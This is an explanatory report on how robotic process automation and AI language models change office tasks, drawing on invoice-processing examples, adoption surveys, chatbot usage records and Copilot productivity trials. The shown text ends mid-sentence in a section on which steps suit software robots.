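# How AI and Robotic Process Automation Change Office Work, Data Analysis and Decision-Making

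## What office work consists of, and the software that does parts of it

Office work consists of recording information, moving it between people and systems, checking it, interpreting it and deciding what to do about it. Payroll, insurance claims, invoices, sales reports and budgets are all made up of these tasks. Computers have long done the arithmetic and storage, and two newer kinds of software can do more of the work. Robotic process automation (RPA) follows a script to operate existing office programs, much as a clerk would with a mouse and keyboard. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, can read and write ordinary text, including documents whose layout differs from sender to sender. Both usually take over some tasks and speed up others, so an account of their effects has to start with the individual tasks.

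### Steps, tasks, processes and jobs

A step is the smallest unit of work that a manager could give to a person or a program, such as entering an invoice number. A task is one or more consecutive steps that a worker handles as a unit. A process is the ordered series of steps that turns a request or document into a finished result, often with several people involved. A job is the set of tasks that an employer gives to one worker, and those tasks can belong to different processes. For example, an accounts clerk may match invoices and also follow up on expense claims.

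Economists mostly use the task as their only unit of analysis. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability that the worker brings. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks further into steps. In its model, the steps and their order are fixed, but the firm chooses which neighbouring steps to bundle into a task and which tasks to bundle into a job. The extra level is useful because software can change how steps are bundled without removing any of them. When a program fills in the invoice record and a clerk confirms it, the invoice is still read and entered, but the clerk now has one short task instead of two longer ones.

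Reading an invoice can be split into smaller steps, since an office could have one person pick out the supplier's name and another the total. Treating the whole reading as a single step is usually harmless, except when a person checks only some of the details.

### One invoice, from arrival to report

Suppose a company orders forty office chairs at €100 each and the supplier sends an invoice for €4,000. The company then processes the invoice in eight steps, which involve different kinds of work.

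| Step | What happens | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The invoice arrives by post or email and joins a queue | A written rule |
| Read | Someone finds the supplier, order number, quantities, tax and total on the page | Interpretation, because layouts differ |
| Key in | Those details go into the accounting system | A written rule |
| Match | The invoice meets the order and the record of delivery | A written rule |
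| Query | Someone finds out why the figures disagree | Interpretation |
| Approve | Someone accepts the debt on the company's behalf | Authority |
| Pay | The money leaves on the due date | A written rule |
| Report | The cost enters the accounts, and a manager learns why spending rose | A rule for the totals, interpretation for the reasons |

Matching is an example of a written rule in practice. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a public dataset of purchases by a multinational paint and coatings company based in the Netherlands, distinguishes two main forms. Two-way matching requires the value of the invoice to agree with the value on the order. Three-way matching adds the goods receipt, the record that the delivery arrived. Amounts often differ by a few cents, so offices allow a tolerance, which *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a collection of test data on risky purchases and payments, writes as ε. If O, G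 and I are the values on the order, goods receipt and invoice, one version of the rule is that |I − O| ≤ ε and |I − G| ≤ ε. If ε is €5, an invoice for €4,003 passes and one for €4,030 goes to a clerk. A program can apply the rule without help, but someone first has to set the tolerance by deciding how much small overcharging the company will accept to save its clerks' time.

Rules can also handle unusual cases. The Dutch dataset includes rent, where a single order line has twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the sum. A program that compared each invoice with the full value of the order would reject all twelve, but a program can handle them correctly by adding them up.

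Even so, order lines are handled in many different ways. The dataset covers 251,734 order lines and about 1.6 million recorded events, a little over six per line, which belong to 42 kinds of activity. Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues, in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, counted 11,973 different sequences of activities, with a median of 64 days from the first event on a line to the last. Not every new sequence required someone to think, since repeated deliveries and unfinished purchases also produce new sequences. Still, the eight-step list describes a typical path and leaves out many actual ones. The company's log names 607 human users and 20 automated ones, but it is hard to tell from these counts who did most of the work, because one automated account can record any number of events.

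The company removed approvals from the log before releasing it. Approval differs in kind from the other steps because it requires the right to commit the firm's money. The University of Kent's *Vignette 1*, a description of invoice handling at a catering firm, mentions that staff stamped, initialled and signed each invoice, and that some invoices also had to go to the chairman. The chairman may well have known less about a given delivery than the clerk did, but had that right. A company can grant it in advance, for instance with a rule that any matched invoice under €500 needs no signature. Whoever writes the rule in effect approves all the later invoices it covers.

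### Clerical work and knowledge work

Clerical work is mainly recording, moving, matching and checking information under set rules, while knowledge work is mainly interpreting information, solving problems or making choices that no rule fixes. The international classification of occupations, as reproduced by the World Health Organization (WHO), makes a similar distinction. It says clerical support workers "record, organise, store, compute and retrieve information", and professionals add to knowledge, apply it or teach it.

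Both definitions include the word "mainly" because one occupation can involve both kinds of work. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, includes matching order forms with invoices, which is clearly clerical. It also includes reconciling or reporting discrepancies, which the ordinary rule doesn't cover.

*Office Procedure as Practical Action*, by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1983), describes a case from an accounting office whose written procedure for paying suppliers had seven steps. An overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, and the original order was missing. A delivery record showed that all eight items had been received, but the files held paid invoices only for items 3 and 8. The files therefore suggested that the company still owed money for six items, while the supplier said the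 overdue invoice was the last one outstanding. A clerk and her supervisor went through the folders until the clerk noticed that the paid invoice for item 8 was page two of a two-page document. The tax on it was too high for item 8 alone, so the missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page one in return.

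None of this appears in the seven steps, but the finished file would look as if the office had followed them. Suchman concluded that clerks' work makes a procedure run smoothly, and that designers who mistake the procedure for a description of that work will leave the hardest part out of their systems. Her evidence is one episode, chosen because it went wrong, so it can't establish how common such repairs are. It does show that a clerical job can involve problem-solving, and that written procedures are a poor guide to how much.

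Clerks also coordinate people. In *Robots are taking clerical jobs, too, studies show* (Gravelle, 2021), Priyadarshini Pennathur, an engineer then at the University of Iowa, said that people see office work as just paperwork, when much of it is coordination and background work "that maybe we don't see". Analysts may also do clerical work, such as copying the same figures from one spreadsheet to another every Monday. It is therefore safer to apply the two labels to steps than to whole jobs, and to describe a job as more or less clerical according to how much of its time goes to each kind of step.

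### Routine work, and what language models change

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Economists' use of the word is narrower than the everyday one. A task can be frequent, dull and easy for almost any adult without being routine in this sense. The paper's office example is deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque, which people can do without being able to state the rules they follow. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. Know-how that people cannot put into words is called tacit.

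Autor and his co-authors applied the definition to official descriptions of occupations, combined with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. They found that from the 1970s on, American workers did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before most offices had computers, the link between computerisation and this shift was small and statistically insignificant. They also cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can replace flexibility in the machine. For example, a company that makes its suppliers submit invoices through a fixed electronic form has turned reading them into a routine step without any advance in reading software.

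Rules work poorly on documents whose format the company can't control. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes how programs that looked for the total at a set place on the page worked for standard layouts but failed when the layout changed. A language model can extract the same details with few or no examples of the task. It learned what a total looks like from the text and images in its training data, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

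Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, described AI as reversing the strengths of older computing, which carried out explicit procedures faultlessly but could not handle tacit ones. AI, he wrote, learns by example and is unreliable with facts and numbers. The point about numbers fits today's models less well than those of early 2024, but the point about learning by example has held up, and handwriting such as a scrawled cheque is now a fair test of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WildHandBench*, gave 18 AI models 500 difficult handwritten documents, two thirds of them in simplified Chinese, and had people transcribe the same images in a single pass without help. People scored 77.09% overall and the best model 71.85%, with the gap coming from tables and formulas. On running text the best model made fewer errors than the people did, by a measure that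 also rewards keeping to the required format. Most invoices are printed, and for printed documents the paper cites a top score of 96.34% on a separate test.

The kind of error the models make matters as much as their error rate. Zhang and colleagues counted an error as driven by expectation when the wrong text was more probable, as language, than the text on the page. Between 63% and 91% of the models' errors met this definition, against 49% for people, who more often left a partial transcription where they could not read the writing. In an accounts office, a plausible wrong name goes through unnoticed, whereas a blank field stops the process and gets somebody's attention.

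Some evidence also suggests that models can put tacit know-how into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o examples of how expert mathematics tutors answered pupils' mistakes and had it write out the steps behind the answers. They then gave 456 beginners one of the model's versions, a version researchers had earlier drawn from interviews with expert tutors, or no guidance. Beginners given the model's steps came closer to expert quality than those given the version from interviews. Tutoring children is quite different from office work such as accounts payable, and GPT-4o scored the answers, with experienced tutors rating a sample as a check. Still, the result undermines the idea that work divides into two fixed kinds, one that follows rules and one that doesn't.

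*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) gives what is probably the best short description of the change: training makes tacit knowledge codifiable for machines but not for humans. Whether a task is routine is still a good guide to whether a script can do it, but no longer to whether software in general can.

### Four kinds of software

RPA is software that operates existing office programs by following a script in which someone has written fixed rules for every choice. Each running copy of a script is called a software robot. According to *Robotic Process Automation Using Process Mining* (2022), a robot in the invoice process can log into the necessary systems, read the invoice image, cross-check the data against other systems, and then post, park or block the invoice.

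A predictive model estimates an unknown fact or a future outcome from past records. For example, it might estimate a 7% chance that something is wrong with a purchase. That estimate has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it, for instance by holding every purchase above 5%. Such models often look for rare events. *ERP-RiskBench* uses a version of the Dutch purchase data in which 3.8% of the lines count as risky, so a model that passed every line would be right 96.2% of the time without catching a single risky one.

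A language model responds to text with text, and current models also accept images. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) stresses that the model cannot act. To look up an order, for example, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result.

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software to reach a stated goal. Weber applies the word more broadly, to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while other authors require tools, planning or control over the order of events. The narrower meaning is more useful for office work because it depends on whether the model chooses the next step. Many RPA platforms now let a script call a language model at a set point, for example to read an invoice before the robot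 posts it, but the software is still a script. It would be an agent if the model itself chose whether to search the order file, look for a missing page or write to the supplier, and continued until the invoice was settled.

### Automated, assisted and manual

A step is automated when software does all of it and no person checks it. It is assisted when software does all or part of it while a person directs or checks it; economists call this "augmented". It is manual when a person does it without AI or RPA. Typing figures into an ordinary spreadsheet is therefore manual, however much computing the spreadsheet does.

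Demirer and colleagues illustrate the difference between assisted and automated steps with a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps and the data scientist reviews only the draft, drafting is assisted, while fetching and analysing are automated because their output goes into the next step unreviewed. Demirer and colleagues use "chain" for a series of AI steps with one check at the end.

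Now take a harder case. An AI reads the invoice for the chairs, a second program matches it to the order and the delivery, and a clerk compares the payment total with the total printed on the invoice before the money goes out. The office would probably say that a person checks every invoice. Step by step, it looks different:

| Step | Who does it | Does the clerk check it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
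| Read the total | AI | Yes | Assisted |
| Read the supplier, order number and bank account | AI | No | Automated |
| Match with order and delivery | Second program | No | Automated |
| Prepare the payment total | Software | Yes | Assisted |

The clerk can't tell from a correct total of €4,000 whether the bank account is right or whether forty chairs arrived. Some errors in the automated steps will make the total wrong, for example if the software calculates the payment from a quantity that the AI misread. Even then, reading the quantity is not an assisted step, because the clerk never compared the quantity with anything.

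Each label applies to a step on a particular invoice, so the same software can be labelled differently on the same day. If the match fails and a clerk sorts out the difference by telephone, the query is manual for that invoice. If the clerk fully checks one invoice in twenty, reading and matching are assisted for that one and automated for the other nineteen. If the clerk clicks "confirm" without checking anything, the step is automated, even though the system records a human approval.

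## Which office tasks AI is used for, and how much time it saves

Researchers use four easily confused measures of AI in office work: exposure, adoption, usage records and time saved. Exposure is an estimate of how much time AI could save, such as half the time an analyst needs for the monthly spending report. Adoption is the share of analysts who use AI for such reports. Usage records count the chatbot conversations about them, and time saved is the number of hours analysts no longer spend on them. A high figure for one measure doesn't guarantee a high figure for another. Spending reports may be highly exposed while few analysts use AI for them, and one analyst can have thirty conversations about a single report without finishing it any sooner.

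### How researchers build the four measures

Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could speed up or do a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Raters make this estimate by judging each task on a list against a fixed standard. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for the task. The method is inexpensive and covers every occupation, but Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found that it gives notably different scores with more recent models. The scores also don't account for whether the employer permits AI, whether the data are confidential or whether the worker wants to use it.

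Adoption means that the people who do a task actually use AI for it. Researchers usually measure it by asking them, so the answers cover only the AI that people notice. If an accounting system uses AI to read each invoice before the clerk opens it, the clerk may truthfully answer that she doesn't use AI, even though software now does a step she used to do. Surveys of workers are therefore better at finding steps that AI assists than steps it automates, and they can't show whether the AI helped.

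Usage records come from the companies that run chatbots. A program sorts a sample of conversations by task. The records don't depend on anyone's memory, and a company can collect millions of them, but they don't cover people who don't use the chatbot and usually don't include the user's job.

Researchers have to measure time saved by comparison, because they can't observe how long the same work would have taken the same person without AI. They can ask people to guess how much time they saved, compare software logs for people with and without the tool, or count finished work per hour. None of these methods shows whether people used the saved time for anything useful.

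### What American workers use AI for

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed adoption figures. They come from an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, run in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each wave had about 5,000 respondents, and the combined data cover 13,920 people in work. Because it isn't practical to ask someone about two thousand possible tasks, the researchers took the ten most important tasks for each person's occupation from O*NET and asked which of them the person did. People picked 4.7 on average. They then marked the tasks for which they regularly used generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

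The respondents are paid members of a commercial panel, so they are not a random sample of Americans. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match official statistics on demographics, employment and occupation. The sample also resembles official data on characteristics they did not weight for, such as earnings, and its rate of ChatGPT use is close to that in a survey that recruited people by postal address. These similarities make it less likely that the panel contains too many computer enthusiasts.

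In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the researchers' summary for Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre. Weekly hours of use among these users stayed flat, so the growth came from new users. The table gives adoption rates for some office tasks.

| Task | Share of people doing it who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Read documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
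| Prepare research reports | 60.7% |
| Analyse data for trends or relationships | 57.5% |
| Prepare data for analysis | 55.4% |
| Obtain formal documentation or authorisation | 45.5% |
| Edit written materials or documents | 45.1% |
| Estimate project development or operational costs | 10.7% |
| Check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% |
| Operate office equipment | 4.1% |
| Record service or repair activities | 0.0% |

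The first four tasks and the last are narrow O*NET categories and the others are broader, so small differences between them mean little. The zero is also uncertain, because Bick and colleagues listed any task with at least 20 observations. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 20 would contain no AI users about a third of the time.

Even so, people use AI most for reading, analysing and writing, which is mostly knowledge work, and much less for checking and recording, which is mostly clerical. Someone who applies for approval has to write an application, which AI can draft, and this may explain why the rate for obtaining authorisation looks like an exception.

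### How well exposure predicts adoption

Bick and colleagues compared AI adoption with six published exposure scores. The best score accounts for 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, and the worst, a 2018 score for machine learning in general, accounts for less than 1%. Eloundou and her co-authors produced three versions of their score, which assume progressively more capable software. These account for 5%, 40% and 50% of the differences between occupations, and 7%, 34% and 44% of the differences between tasks.

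To find where exposure scores mispredict adoption, Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating the two, using the version of the scores that assumes the most capable software. The "expected" column below shows the adoption rate the line gives for each occupation, which is the typical rate for its exposure and not a forecast made in advance.

| Occupation | Expected from exposure | Actual |
|---|---|---|
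| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Operations research analysts | 61.0% | 33.0% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61.0% | 34.4% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |

Most of the office occupations that use AI much less than expected are clerical. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may have weaker technical skills or less reason to try AI, and that standard procedures, compliance rules and confidential data limit their use of it. Chief executives, by contrast, can mostly decide how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

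Another possible reason is how the survey measures adoption. When an employer automates data entry, the software does the typing and the remaining keyers handle whatever it could not read, perhaps without using AI themselves. The 26.7% adoption rate among data entry keyers is therefore good evidence that most of them don't regularly use an AI assistant, but AI could still be doing a lot of data entry or very little.

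Exposure is even less useful for predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Occupation accounts for about 18% of the variation between workers in whether they use AI at all, and its exposure score accounts for about 8%. Asking the accounts team whether they use AI would therefore tell a manager more than looking at their occupations or exposure scores.

### Why use is "widespread but shallow"

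Over 80% of occupations and over 40% of tasks have AI adoption rates above 20%. But only 2.8% of tasks have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. AI has reached many kinds of work, though in most of them fewer than half of workers use it, a pattern Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow."

Adoption rates are much higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker counts as a user after using AI for any one task. About 15% of occupations have adoption rates above 70%, although no task does. Suppose an occupation has five tasks, each with 30% adoption, and using AI for one doesn't affect the chance of using it for another. The chance that a worker uses it for none of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of workers would count as users. In reality, the same people tend to use AI for several tasks, which lowers the figure.

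AI use within each task is limited mainly because it is concentrated among people who use AI for several tasks. The task alone accounts for 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. When Bick and colleagues also accounted for who the worker was, the figure rose to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference between workers. For example, two analysts can be the same age and do the same tasks, yet one can use AI all day while the other never uses it.

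Practice may explain part of the difference. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may just be keener on AI, so Bick and colleagues also looked at people whose other tasks were ones where AI is popular. When this raised adoption across a worker's other tasks by 10 percentage points, adoption for the task in question was 5.4 to 7.0 points higher. This supports the idea that people learn to use AI on one task and apply the skill to others, provided that keen users don't choose jobs with tasks where AI is popular. Bick and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing people within occupational groups, but the groups are too broad to remove it.

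### What chatbot records count

Chatbot records differ from survey answers on which tasks people use AI for. For each of 332 task categories, Bick and colleagues compared the share of all AI use in their survey with the share in published records from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlations between the survey and the three sets of records were only 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The records did not match one another much better. The highest correlation was 0.38, between ChatGPT and Claude.

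Much of the disagreement comes from a few categories. Over 15% of the ChatGPT messages were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of US workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists that task. Far more workers than that edit documents, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. If a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording, the right O*NET category would be drafting legal documents. But nothing in the message shows that the user is a lawyer, so the sorting program classifies it as generic editing. Requests from accountants, nurses and teachers are misclassified in the same way, which concentrates use in a few generic categories. In the three sets of records, the ten largest categories hold between 46% and 61% of all use, compared with 22% in the survey.

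Even a perfect sorting program would not turn chat counts into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

C = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing it who use AI, and n is the number of chats that each use takes. If letters and spending reports are equally common and half of the people who write each of them use AI, adoption is the same. But if a letter takes one chat and a report takes ten, reports will have ten times as many chats.

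The survey also has a weakness, because it counts each pairing of worker and task once, whether the worker uses AI for that task once a week or forty times a day. This spreads use more evenly across tasks than a count of requests would. Editing makes up only 0.1% of AI use in the survey because it appears on so few people's lists. The survey is clearly better for learning which jobs use AI, while chat records are better for learning what people ask a chatbot to do. Using chat records to rank occupations would be a mistake.

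Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since started to sort conversations by what they produce, which avoids some of the trouble. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that 20% of work conversations produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary. These figures cover its chatbot and Cowork, its agent for office work. They exclude requests sent to Claude directly by a company's own software, such as when an accounts department has it read ten thousand invoices overnight. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that such requests were more often for coding and office administration than chatbot conversations were, so figures for the chatbot probably understate clerical uses.

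The June edition also has a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their conversations. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions fell under management tasks. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for other things, and many respondents did name management as something AI can't do. Some of the gap could equally come from the sorting problem, if a manager's request to shorten a memo counts as an editor's task. In the same survey, 86% of respondents said that AI made their work faster. Anthropic surveyed only its own users and dropped those with fewer than five sessions, so people who tried Claude and gave up are largely missing from that figure.

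### The Copilot experiment

A fairer test randomly chooses which workers get AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment of this kind with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms. The tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Microsoft's programs for email (Outlook), documents (Word) and meetings (Teams). Each firm decided how many licences to hand out at random and recruited enough workers for a comparison group. A firm with 50 licences, for example, needed at least 100 participants.

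The researchers used telemetry (automatic records of software use) to work out how long each person spent in each program. This avoids the wishful answers people might give if asked how much time they had saved, but it measures time in a program rather than time on a task. For example, time spent reading a summary of an email conversation in another window may not count as email.

In the latest estimates, which cover the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 17%. Across everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, the cut was about 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the updated paper. The 1.4-hour figure, called the intention-to-treat effect, is more reliable because the offer was made at random. Those who chose to use Copilot may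 have differed from the rest to begin with, for instance because they had more email.

To estimate the effect on users without comparing them directly with non-users, researchers divide:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ extra share of people who use the tool because of the offer

If the offer saves 1.4 hours on average and raises the share of users by 70 percentage points, the saving per additional user would be two hours. This calculation assumes that the offer changed nothing for people who don't count as users, so the result depends heavily on who counts as one. An early abstract by Dillon and colleagues gave a saving of three hours (25%) for users, and another draft gave 3.6 hours (31%) for regular users, but the effect of the offer was almost the same as now, at 1.4 and 1.3 hours respectively. Counting only regular users raises the figure because it credits them with any time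 that occasional users saved. The larger figures still circulate, but the 1.4 hours is the better guide for a company deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff.

The draft with the 1.3-hour estimate also gives results for other activities:

| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change from being offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.65 hours | 1.29 hours less |
| Email outside regular hours | 2.19 hours | 0.30 hours less |
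| Working time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 hours | 1.44 hours more |
| Email conversations answered | 13.56 | No detectable change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | No detectable change |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | No detectable change |

People answered as many emails as before, in less time and with fewer interruptions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report covering over 6,000 workers at 56 of the firms, found that they also replied somewhat faster, but in the full sample the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

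Dillon and colleagues found no detectable change in the number or mix of tasks people did. For email conversations, the margin of error in the draft excludes an increase of more than about 1%. The margin is much wider for documents because only 2,525 of the participants used Word regularly, so the number of completed documents could have risen by as much as 10% without the experiment reliably detecting it. The one sign of a change in documents was that regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner when at least one colleague also worked on them, a saving of 25% on an average of twelve days. Documents with a single author showed no such gain.

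The results for meetings are harder to interpret. Copilot can transcribe and summarise meetings, and people used it in Teams more than anywhere else, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that some people skip meetings because they can read the summary, while others move more work into meetings because the software takes the notes, and that these effects may cancel out.

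The results are averages over very different firms, and the experiment is not well suited to explaining why some gained more than others. It randomly assigned Copilot to workers within each firm, but it did not randomize which firms trained their staff or had the most email to begin with. Being offered Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.43 hours among workers with many close colleagues who also had it and by 1.16 hours among those with few, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even in the group with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the comparison can't show what happens when a whole department gets it and can redesign its processes.

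Another limit is that the workers used Copilot in its first year, in 2023 and 2024, when it mostly drafted and summarised text on request. The experiment is still good evidence of how people respond to a new assistant, but the two-hour saving is not an estimate of how much time current software could save.

### Customer support and government offices

Time saved on email is hard to convert into output, because sending more emails isn't a goal in itself. In customer support, output can be measured in issues resolved. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could send, change or ignore. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour, equivalent to spending about 13%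 less time on each issue.

Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced workers became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The model was trained on past conversations at the company, so it probably gave beginners access to what good colleagues already knew how to say. The estimate compares workers who already had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. The company didn't randomly assign who got it first, which makes the evidence weaker, but the outcome is much closer to what an employer cares about than hours in Outlook. Unlike in most office jobs, another customer was always waiting, so workers could use any time saved on the next issue.

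Two British government trials show how much estimates of time saved depend on how they are made. In a cross-government trial of Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, the Government Digital Service (2025) asked participants how much time they saved, and the average answer was 26 minutes a day. That is a little over two hours in a five-day week, about the same as the email saving for users in the Copilot experiment. But the civil servants were estimating their savings across all their work, there was no comparison group, and people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

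The Department for Business and Trade (2025) evaluated its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months and found no robust evidence that the tool had raised productivity. Its staff also reported saving time, and most were satisfied with Copilot. When evaluators watched people do set tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department had not designed the evaluation mainly to measure productivity and collected limited data on it, so the evaluation does not rule out a gain. Staff had reported saving time on data analysis as well, so people can evidently report savings on tasks where Copilot slows them down.

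### What agents have changed

These trials all tested assistants that answer one request at a time, but usage records show people handing larger pieces of work to AI agents. Anthropic's June 2026 report compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chatbot and Cowork. The median session in Claude Code, an agent Anthropic built for programmers but that others also use, contained one human prompt. About a third of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people using them to produce different things, and two thirds from people delegating more of the same kind of work.

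Office workers use agents for much the same chores they already do. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes about half of all use as "the work around the work", tasks that come with many jobs but are rarely anyone's main responsibility. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the figures come from 1.2 million sessions in May 2026 at more than 600,000 organisations, and the largest category was business processes and operations, at 33.4%. These are again usage records from one company, sorted by a program. They show that many offices use agents for administration, but not what share of offices do or how much time it saves them.

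The evidence closest to a measure of output comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Sales staff closed more sales each, the company processed more contracts per person, and individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools. The researchers followed the same people over time, so hiring more productive staff can't explain the rise in individual output. Other changes in those months, such as rising demand for the company's products, could also have contributed. Anthropic also sells these tools and has staff who are unusually good at using them, so its figures are better read as an early sign of what is possible than as a guide to an ordinary insurance office.

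The hours agents work also can't be counted as hours saved. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though it is unclear how much of the increase is due to agents.

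## Rule-based clerical work and software robots

Surveys of AI use mostly miss software robots, although some companies have used them since the mid-2000s to enter data, match records and update customer accounts. A robot's script has to be far more detailed than the instructions a clerk would need.

### How a software robot works

Suppose the supplier of the forty office chairs enters its invoice in a web form, and the buyer's accounting system is a separate program. A robot could then process the invoice like this:

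1. It logs in to the website with its own username and password and opens the oldest invoice in the queue.
2. It finds the field for the total by the field's internal name, its label or its position on the screen.
3. It copies the €4,000, the order number and the supplier's name.
4. It looks up the order in the accounting system and applies a rule, such as "continue if the invoice and the order differ by no more than €5".
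5. It types the details into a new invoice record and saves it.
6. It adds the time, the invoice number and each of its actions to a log.
7. If a field was empty or the amounts differed by more than €5, it skips step 5 and puts the invoice in a clerk's queue with the reason.

A robot can follow the same pattern across more systems. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation*, give the example of a robot that takes an applicant's social security number from a loan application, enters it in a credit agency's system, copies the credit score into the lender's own system, applies the preapproval rules and sends the customer a notice.

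Exceptions can be business exceptions, such as an invoice with no order number, or system exceptions, such as an accounting program that is down. In both cases the robot passes on only problems that its script can detect. At the British mobile phone company Telefónica O2, some keen customers pre-ordered the same iPhone several times, and the robot shipped every order because each one met the rules. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) point out in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* that a clerk would probably have realised that each customer wanted one phone. O2 had to add "common sense" rules that it had never needed to write down for its clerks.

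### Macros, screen scrapers and other alternatives

Several older kinds of software also move data between programs or carry out steps without a person. They differ mainly in how they reach the data and who has to build them.

| Software | How it works | Who usually builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Repeats a series of actions, usually in one program on one person's computer | The person who uses it |
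| Screen scraper | Copies data from the screen, often by replaying a recording of what a user did | Office or IT staff |
| Software robot | Operates the screens of several programs under a script, with its own login and a central log | Trained office staff, with support from IT |
| Direct connection (API) | Lets two programs exchange data without using their screens | Programmers |
| Business process management system | Moves each case through the whole process and assigns steps to people or programs | Programmers |

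The line between a robot and a screen scraper is not sharp. A director at Blue Prism, the company that made O2's robot software, told Lacity and colleagues that screen scrapers copied a user's actions exactly and failed if anyone touched the screen. But Blue Prism was selling the alternative, and robots can also fail when a screen changes. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital whose robot broke whenever insurers changed their websites or the hospital made its quarterly update to its patient records system. The hospital eventually built an API for the robot to use.

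That hospital's software is a hard case for the definition of RPA. It still counts as a robot if the script also operates ordinary program screens, but if all the data went through APIs, it would be a direct connection between systems. A direct connection is usually more reliable, but both systems have to support one and somebody has to pay programmers to build it. RPA appeals to offices because it works with the programs they already have.

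### Which steps suit a robot

RPA suits steps that are high-volume, standardised, rule-based and stable. High volume spreads the cost of writing the script over many cases. If the work is standardised, one script can handle most cases. The rules must be clear because a robot can't use judgement. Stability matters because someone has to revise the script whenever a screen or a rule changes.

O2 had a simpler test, which was that a robot had to save at least three full-time posts. The saving is roughly

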